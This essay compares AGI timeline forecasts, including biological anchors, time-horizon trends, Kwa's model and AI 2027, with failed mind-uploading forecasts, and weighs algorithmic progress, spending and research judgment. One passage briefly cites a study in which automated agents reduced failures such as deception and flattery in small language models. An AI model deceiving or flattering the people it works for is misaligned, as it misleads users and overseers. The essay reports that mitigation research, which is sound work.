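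That step depends entirely on the 2.5% figure. Crox admitted that it was hard to ground in data and that he would have found anything from 1% to 10% plausible. He estimates that the measured growth rates account for only about half of the change in the date, and that the other half comes from a new guess about what AGI needs.

Crox's scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035. In the earliest, AI does every cognitive task by the end of 2026, which will not happen. It is too early to judge his average of 2030.

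Alexander's comparison therefore tests the forecast's supply-side inputs. Nobody can measure how much compute AGI requires until an AGI exists. The record since 2020 would look much the same whether the requirement is 10^32 operations, 10^35 or something else.

### The objections to Biological Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argued in 2021 that the method was unsound because the brain is only one design, and a machine built differently might need far more or far less computing. Averaging several such estimates doesn't help if none of them has much to do with the machine people will build. Yudkowsky also expected someone to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant.

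His argument for a date before 2050 was simpler. Either existing methods would succeed quickly, or researchers would have decades to find better ones.

He also invoked "Platt's law", a joke that people always predict human-level AI is about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 median was exactly thirty years away. Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparing the report with past failed forecasts did little to undermine it. Armstrong and Sotala's data only weakly support the joke, and Cotra's 2022 update broke the pattern with a median eighteen years away.

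The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist instead objected that the model depended mostly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford any amount the model requires, even enough to rerun evolution. He also pointed out, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her rate of algorithmic progress on one study of image recognition. That rate turned out to be the input that mattered most.

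The forecast date depends heavily on a few growth rates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's compute requirement but took hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress from the forecasts of people with strong track records, which moved the median to about 2090. Another forecaster adjusted the inputs to fit his own views and recalls getting around 2030. A critic asked why, if the method could produce either 2030 or 2050, its users didn't admit that their intuition came first. The forecaster replied that playing with the model had changed his intuition.

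Alexander defends the method in part. He argues that progress since 2020 has been smooth and has mostly come from more effective compute, as Cotra expected, and that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has replaced the current one. He says the strangest anchors hardly matter because the very high and very low ones cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days, gives nearly the same date as using all of them.

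He is less convincing when he says that task length makes little difference on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. In the example above, going from one-second to one-year tasks adds 7.5 orders of magnitude, a delay of about seven years at the measured growth rate.

A user of the forum LessWrong rejected the defence in a reply a few days later. The user accepted that rough estimates can work when each step is off by a factor of two or so, since the errors partly cancel, but argued that they fail if one step has no connection to reality. To show that a forecast can be unreliable even when its extremes cancel, the user imagined an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one end and the arrival of helpful aliens at the other. The middle of the forecast might look sensible, but a prime minister would be right to distrust it.

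The reply also argued that something like Yudkowsky's new approach had already appeared. Since 2024, AI companies have improved their models partly by letting them reason for longer before they answer. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times more training compute than the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Another commenter thought longer reasoning had given AI about two years of nearly free progress, but that this couldn't continue for long because the extra reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

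Yudkowsky was closer than Cotra on the date, but it is harder to say that he was right about the reason. Models that reason for longer are still large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and forecasters can still describe their progress in terms of effective compute. His objection to the anchors themselves has not been tested, because it concerns how much compute AGI would require.

One commenter on Alexander's article suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a faster rate for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander doubted this, saying that she had only one study to work from and that even rounding its rate up would have left her date too late. She also knew of an older study, but it suggested similar or slower progress. Alexander was right that rounding up would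 not have been enough. If Cotra had used the 1.7-fold rate from the image-recognition study unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years to cross instead of 22, and that four-year reduction is much smaller than the correction the data required.

Her model understated the uncertainty. According to Alexander, it gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had traced the problem to the model's use of a single fixed value for the rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range.

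### How fast algorithms improve

The correction to Cotra's forecast rests on algorithms having improved 3-fold a year. Researchers still disagree about that number.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Training image-recognition networks | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | Training language models | 2.8-fold |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive's guess for the field | About 4-fold |
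| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Algorithmic efficiency, from benchmark scores | About 6-fold |

Epoch's figure comes from its finding that the computing needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that this is misleading because most of the gain came from two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the adoption of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

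Suppose the Transformer was ten times better than the design it replaced in 2018, and a hundred times better at the larger scale of 2025. A measurement like Epoch's would record a further tenfold improvement between those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm. The essay estimates that other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, which matches Cotra's 1.3-fold rate.

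This doesn't rescue her forecast, because AI companies benefit from an improvement whether or not it fits a narrow definition of an algorithm. The essay's own example is a program called nanochat, which matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for $73 of training instead of about $43,000. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. The author suggests a rough breakdown:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware;
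- 5-fold from better learning methods;
- 2.5-fold from running the same calculations more efficiently;
- 8-fold from better training data.

Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is between Cotra's rate and Epoch's. Data accounts for the largest part. But this is one small model, and the author, who has no experience training language models, offers the breakdown as a guess.

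Some estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. One analysis of the data gives a 60-fold reduction a year and another gives 16-fold. The author settles on about 20-fold for the coming year, with a range from 2 to 200. These rates shouldn't go into Cotra's formula, because developers who are catching up can learn from stronger models, for instance by training on their answers, and developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from.

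The sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is easier to compare with Cotra's. Combined with the measured growth in physical computing, it would close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in nine years instead of twelve years.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable yet, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

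Kaplan's figure makes Cotra's forecast for physical computing look better. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, so a model that took 10^26 in 2026 would mean growth of about 3.2-fold a year. At Cotra's 2.8-fold rate, a 2026 model would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations, which is within Kaplan's limit. The 3.6-fold rate in Alexander's check would have exceeded that limit. Other companies may have trained larger models, so this comparison doesn't establish the rate for the whole industry.

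It also suggests that some outsiders have underestimated algorithmic progress. They usually can't observe it directly, so they estimate how much a model has improved and subtract the part they attribute to extra computing power. If they overestimate how much computing power was added, they attribute too little of the improvement to algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better algorithms.

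### Forecasts from the length of tasks

Since 2025 many forecasters have stopped estimating what a brain needs and have looked at what AI can do. The non-profit METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes about half the time. This length, the AI's time horizon, has grown roughly exponentially. To forecast, one picks a target length and counts the doublings:

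years = doubling time × log2(target / current length)

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses a stricter standard of 80% success. The calculation starts from tasks of about 26 minutes. If that horizon doubles every 170 days, AI should manage month-long tasks in about four years, around 2029. The author expects AI research to speed up substantially at about that point, but says he isn't confident in extending the trend that far.

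The trend has already sped up once. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024, and that Epoch's own index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April of that year. This was around when companies began training models to reason at length.

A small change in the doubling time can matter a lot. Suppose AI can do six-hour tasks and the next doubling takes five months, close to the figures Alexander gave in early 2026. After eight doublings, it could do tasks that take a person about nine months of full-time work.

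| If each doubling takes | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.4 years |
| The same time | 3.3 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 4.8 years |

The gap widens with every further doubling. In the model that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in December 2025, changing this one setting can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa points this out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Although he works at METR, which measures time horizons, he thinks the concept is too poorly defined for a forecast to depend on it so heavily.

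Kwa's alternative has eight inputs instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons. It estimates the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do, which rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. People do the rest, so research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). When AI does half the tasks, research goes twice as fast, and at 99% it goes a hundred times as fast, if there is enough compute. Kwa put the share in January 2026 at 25 to 50%, and his median date for reaching 99% is 2032.

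This model still includes the requirement that Cotra took from biology, but it now depends on how steeply the curve rises. By Kwa's formula, going from 50% to 99% takes between a thousand and 240 million times more effective compute. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that would take about three to eight years. The speed-up from AI's own research would shorten that time, while a slowdown in computing would lengthen it.

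Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He calls his inputs educated guesses and says he built the model in about fifteen hours. He would like to test it on past data but doubts he can, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented this as a plausible story, and some of them expected these developments to take longer.

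They have changed their dates several times since. In December 2024, one author expected AGI in 2032. That forecast moved to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2033 in July after the group corrected errors in its model. The slip rate was −3 over the first four months and 8 over the next three. Over periods this short, the slip rate mostly reflects the forecaster's changes of mind and is weak evidence of whether AGI is getting further away.

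In early 2026 the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with events. Progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as they expected, and most of the others were on schedule. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, they calculated that the scenario's main events would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

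Later in 2026 the dates moved the other way, when the AI Futures Project, run by the same authors, reported slightly shorter timelines. Its model now uses evidence besides time horizons. The first milestone it forecasts is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

### Where the medians stand

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Median |
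|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | The same, with a lower bar | 2040 |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Crox | 2025 | Full automation of the economy | 2030 (mean) |
| Kwa | 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
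| Lifland | 2026 | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |

The recent dates are much earlier, partly because the targets are easier. An AI that writes all of a company's code might not be able to do a lawyer's job. People who expect coding to be automated by 2029 often expect AGI a year or more later.

Forecasts also moved earlier when the question stayed the same. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Metaculus forecasters once expected AGI in about fifty years, but by 2025 they expected it in about five.

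Forecasts can still depend more on how a question is worded than on the evidence. The 2023 survey also asked researchers when machines would do all human jobs, which depends on employers adopting them as well as on what the machines can do. The median answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task.

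## Which of the errors recur in AGI forecasts

Forecasts of mind uploading had five faults that could also spoil a forecast of AGI:

- They treated the date when computers would be fast enough as a guide to when an emulation would exist.
- They gave the least study to the step that ended up deciding the date.
- They applied to humans a method that had never worked on a worm.
- They counted on money and staff that never came.
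- They aimed at a goal vague enough for people to announce it early.

### From computing power to ability

Computers as powerful as Bostrom forecast in 1998 arrived roughly on time, but AGI did not follow. Similarly, chips able to simulate a worm's neurons arrived without leading to a worm emulation.

Since then, AI researchers have found something that emulation has never had, a measured relation between computing and performance. Companies train a language model by making it predict the next word of a text, over and over. The loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training computing grows. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. A simple version is:

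L = E + k × C^(−a)

Some of a language model's loss would remain however good the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, the avoidable loss, falls as a power of the number of operations used in training. Researchers fit this curve to their results. A 2022 fit by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind implies an exponent of about −0.15 if developers balance the size of the model against the amount of text, so each tenfold increase in computing removes about 29% of the avoidable loss. A company can train a few cheap models, fit the curve and predict the loss of a much more expensive one before paying for it.

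Nobody can do this for emulation, because a faster computer doesn't make a worm model more like a worm.

Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that carry a genuine signal, and Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that they have "mostly held". It is less clear that they can be used to forecast AGI. Alexander puts AGI twelve tenfold increases beyond GPT-3. Over that range, the formula predicts that the avoidable loss will fall to 1.6% of its starting value, but not what a model with that loss could do. Nobody knows what loss a model needs before it can run a research project.

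Forecasters use the trend in the length of tasks that AI can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Such rapid growth makes measurement errors matter less. If the true length were a tenth of the measured one, AI would need 3.3 more doublings, which would take just under two years. But the trend comes mostly from software tasks with a clear finish, and it may not hold for other kinds of work.

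AGI forecasts repeat this error in a milder form. Emulation forecasters had to infer directly from FLOP/s when a mind could be emulated. AGI forecasters can predict a model's loss from compute well and its benchmark performance fairly well, so they have to guess only at the last step, from benchmark performance to AGI.

### The input with the least study

The step of inferring brain function from structure held up emulation, and Sandberg could only guess how long it would take. Cotra's AGI forecast neglected algorithmic progress, which made her date too late.

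The errors went in opposite directions because one came from omitting a necessary step and the other from misjudging a rate. A forecast that leaves out the work of turning a wiring map into a working model will give too early a date, whereas an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress can be too low as easily as too high.

Wider reading would not have corrected Cotra's forecast, because the other evidence she cited, like the image-recognition study, pointed to slower progress. Software for a class of planning problems had halved its solving time every 13 months over 21 years, and a 2013 review of six fields found that the computing required halved every 13 to 36 months. Those rates equal gains of 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year, compared with the 3-fold annual gain that followed. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Researchers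 had already found most of the simple improvements for the image test, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve.

Something similar may now be happening with estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, which strongly affect the date in models like Kwa's. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR then studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with AI assistance accounting for about 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). That suggests a speed-up from AI of around 1.8 times.

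The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which would put AI's own contribution at about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. METR also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

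AGI forecasts clearly repeat the error of neglecting an input. The record of uploading forecasts shows that this error can ruin a forecast, but it gives no reason to expect the next surprise in AGI to be a delay. So far, AGI surprises have mostly been progress that came sooner than expected.

### Working systems at small scale

Brain emulation researchers have no complete emulation of a worm to build on, whereas AI developers have working systems at every size, down to a copy of GPT-2 that costs $73 to train. Developers can therefore test a method cheaply on a small system and see whether it still works on a larger one.

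In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten common failures, including deception and flattery, in small language models. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Nobody has demonstrated the equivalent in emulation, which would be a rule learned from the worm that correctly sets the parameters of a fly's neurons.

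A reasonable objection to this comparison is that AI research may have no equivalent of the worm. A complete worm emulation would do everything a worm does, so it would be a true small case of a human emulation. A small language model is a small case of a large one, but it isn't obvious that either is a small case of AGI. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best AI models as "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Nobody has built an AI with the even abilities of, say, a ten-year-old, which developers could then try to scale up to those of an adult.

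The objection limits what small systems can show about generality, but their results still have a record of predicting how larger systems will perform, and on the whole AGI forecasts don't share this fault. If large models had repeatedly failed to do what small ones suggested, forecasters would have found out within months. Emulation forecasters have waited decades for their first such test.

### Money that did arrive

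Markram's forecast of a simulated human brain and Schons's dates both depend on budgets far larger than the field has had. Cotra's AI forecast also depended on a huge rise in spending, but spending rose about as she expected.

The cost of AI agents alone shows the difference in scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. Fifty people using that much on 250 working days would use $30 million, about as much as the world may spend on brain emulation in a year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day.

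AI companies can also buy something like extra labor. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months with the best agents. These figures measure activity and opinion, and some of the agents' work is no doubt poor. But the emulation field has fewer than 500 people and no comparable way to expand its workforce quickly.

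Part of the reason for the difference is that companies can sell a language model that falls far short of AGI and use the income to develop the next one, while a half-finished fly emulation has few customers.

AGI forecasts could still run into this problem later, because they assume that spending will keep growing. Sarma and colleagues think another "AI winter" remains plausible, with possible causes including a technical plateau, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. If six of the twelve orders of magnitude in effective compute between GPT-3 and AGI remain, closing the gap would take about six years at the measured growth rate of 10.7-fold a year. If physical training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would take almost thirteen years, and possibly longer, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

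So far this error has not recurred in AGI forecasts. Forecasters who expect spending to keep rising until AGI arrives are still making an assumption, but it has held for six years.

### Vague goals

In 2026 a company could announce an emulated fly even though its engineers had set by hand how strongly the brain's signals steered the body. There is at least as much room for disagreement about what counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues use the term mainly for AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, while other definitions require AI to do nearly any cognitive task or to have the abilities of a well-educated adult.

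Sarma and colleagues report that asking AI researchers about the same definition in different ways can move their answers by ten to fifteen years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. News about AI can't easily explain why one date moved more than three times as far as the other. More likely, many respondents had no settled view of when all labour would be automated.

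Even narrower goals can be hard to define. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink long timelines once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research, but companies already measure automation differently. OpenAI counts tasks that agents finish without help, and reports 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure. Either company could pass 50% by its own measure well before it would by the other's.

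Better definitions wouldn't settle every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

AGI forecasts are also vague about what they predict, and the problem may be worse than it is for brain emulation. Brain emulation at least has the roadmap's criteria, which would rule out an emulated fly that can't learn. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" could be right by one common definition and decades off by another. This vagueness makes forecasts hard to score, though it doesn't make them systematically early or late.

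### AGI's own unmeasured step

Emulation stalled at a step that the published dates had mostly left out. AGI may have one too. OpenAI's figures for its own research offer some clues about where to look:

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents finished a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had of tasks half as long in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task the agents could handle more than doubled in seven months. But the mix of tasks changed, so they may not have been comparable. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give the agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

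Success rates also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Agents can therefore struggle even with ordinary engineering whose results are easy to check.

Research judgment, often called taste, is a better candidate for the missing step. It involves deciding which problem to work on and which experiment to run next, and interpreting the result. OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents for lacking it. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sampled, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" in keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas.

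Several groups tried to measure research judgment in 2026, with mixed results:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Pick the better of two AI safety proposals | Worse than experienced researchers |
| IdeaTaste | Propose research that resembles what scientists went on to publish | Good on broad directions, poor on specific methods |
| TasteVal | Plan a series of experiments on a set problem | Better than experts |

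Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. With only 92 pairs, chance could move a score by about five points in either direction, so the model may have done little better than guessing. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

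IdeaTaste (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature as of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and compared them with the work researchers in those fields published in 2026. This has the advantage of using real events instead of opinions, but an excellent idea that no human group pursued would score badly.

The most favourable result for AI comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026). In each of eight tasks, the model being tested planned the experiments and the same separate coding agent carried them out, so programming skill didn't affect the score. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error on the 2.3 figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be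 small.

By that measure, the best models' experimental judgment has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But Sherburn found that the models' final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months. A forecaster could use the same experiment to argue for either a sudden speed-up or steady progress.

The three results are more consistent than they first appear. In TasteVal, somebody has already chosen the problem and a way to score the answer, and AI does very well. Chen and colleagues found the same with their ten failures. Their agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve the results. AI does worse in TASTE and IdeaTaste, where it has to judge what is worth doing and has no score to improve.

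The unmeasured step toward AGI may therefore be the move from scorable work to work that nobody can score yet. That would be a serious gap because most of the evidence for rapid progress comes from scored work. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic covers well-defined tasks, and so do most time-horizon tests. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) argue more generally in *Science at the Frontier* that faster work on some scientific tasks may add little if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. By Kwa's formula, research would go at most five times as fast if AI took over everything except the fifth that depends on judgment.

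Checking results could slow research in the same way. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians have software that can verify a formal proof, but most fields have nothing so reliable.

AI's judgment is still much easier to measure than the neuron behavior researchers need to understand to emulate a worm. Measuring the neurons would take thousands of hours of experiments on living animals, which nobody has paid for. Researchers can test each new AI model soon after its release, and companies have every reason to pay for better scores. Because people have started to measure judgment, it is less likely to delay AGI for decades. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing from METR's report that there is no clear bottleneck and that AI could be improving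 itself without people in less than a year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that part of the argument.

### Several parts or several routes

Emulation can't arrive until its slowest part is ready. If it needs three parts, and each independently has a 50% chance of being ready by 2040, the chance that all three will be ready by then is only 12.5%.

People might reach AGI by more than one method, and only the fastest has to work. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of success by 2040, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

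1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875

The expected dates also differ. If the completion date of each item follows a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of ten years, the last of three required parts has an even chance of being ready by about 2048, and the first of three alternative routes by about 2032. A forecaster who learned from uploading to add years for every uncertain item would be wrong to do so when the items are alternatives.

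Bostrom and Kurzweil expected AI to advance by copying the brain's principles, but it advanced by training large networks instead. Yudkowsky's argument for AGI before 2050 likewise relied on there being alternative routes to it.

The 87.5% figure is still too high for AGI. Today's methods have by far the most money and people, while other approaches are less developed and emulation is very unlikely to produce AGI first. If three routes had chances of 50%, 20% and 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 60%, not much higher than the leading route's 50%.

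Each route also needs several parts. If each of the three routes needed three parts, and every part had an even chance of success, the overall chance would drop to 33%. The routes aren't independent either. Most need advanced chips, electricity and investors, so a war or a financial crisis could delay most of them at once. Having several routes makes AGI more likely than uploading to arrive early, but by much less than the simple sum suggests.

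### What the missed uploading dates imply

One view is that the missed uploading dates are a reason to expect AGI later. The two fields share a forecasting method and some forecasters, and it is sensible to be suspicious of a method that has already produced dates that were too early.

Forecasters of uploading and AGI may share bad habits, such as neglecting the input they understand least, even though the two technologies face different obstacles. Some would say that uploading has no bearing on AGI, because AGI doesn't have to copy a brain. Emulation is stuck on synapse strengths, ion channels and the chemistry of learning, and a language model needs none of these. In Caviola and Saad's survey, 89% of the experts thought a computer with subjective experience was unlikely to arrive before AGI, though they may simply have been confident that AGI was close.

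A third view is that the record justifies only wider uncertainty. This makes both early and late dates more likely, though it is easily mistaken for a reason to expect delay. Suppose a forecaster gives 2035 as the median date for AGI, with a standard deviation of five years. The chance of AGI before 2030 is 16%, as is the chance after 2040. Doubling the standard deviation to ten years raises both to 31%. Alexander criticises people who treat an imperfect forecast as permission to assume that nothing unusual will happen soon. Cotra's range turned out to be too narrow, mostly on the early side.

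Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief, can show how strong the case for delay is. Take the hypothesis that machine minds generally arrive later than compute-based forecasts predict, and start by giving it even odds. If it is true, missed uploading dates are very likely, say 95%. But they are also likely if it is false, say 80%, because emulation had its own problems with data and money, and any list of technologies that don't exist yet contains dates that have slipped. The updated probability is:

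(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The missed dates raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to only 54%. If a forecaster expected AGI in 2033 if the hypothesis is false and in 2043 if it is true, this change would move their average date later by about five months.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the second one. Someone who put the chance of the missed dates at just 40% if the hypothesis were false would end up at 70%. To defend the 40%, they would have to explain why emulation should have arrived on time despite so little money and so few measurements of living neurons.

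It would also be wrong to count the eight missed dates as separate evidence, because they aren't independent. Two belong to Markram's plan, three concern the same worm, and Dalrymple described himself as a disciple of Kurzweil. Applying the same update eight times would raise the probability to 80%, but the first few misses already provided most of the evidence.

The record of AGI forecasts is more directly relevant than that of uploading forecasts. Cotra's 2050 date now looks too late. Suppose the chance of seeing this was 20% if machine minds generally arrive later than forecast, and 50% otherwise. Including this evidence lowers the probability that they generally arrive late from 54% to 32%. On these figures, this one forecast outweighs the whole record of missed uploading dates. The evidence is provisional, though, because AGI hasn't arrived and could still take until 2050.
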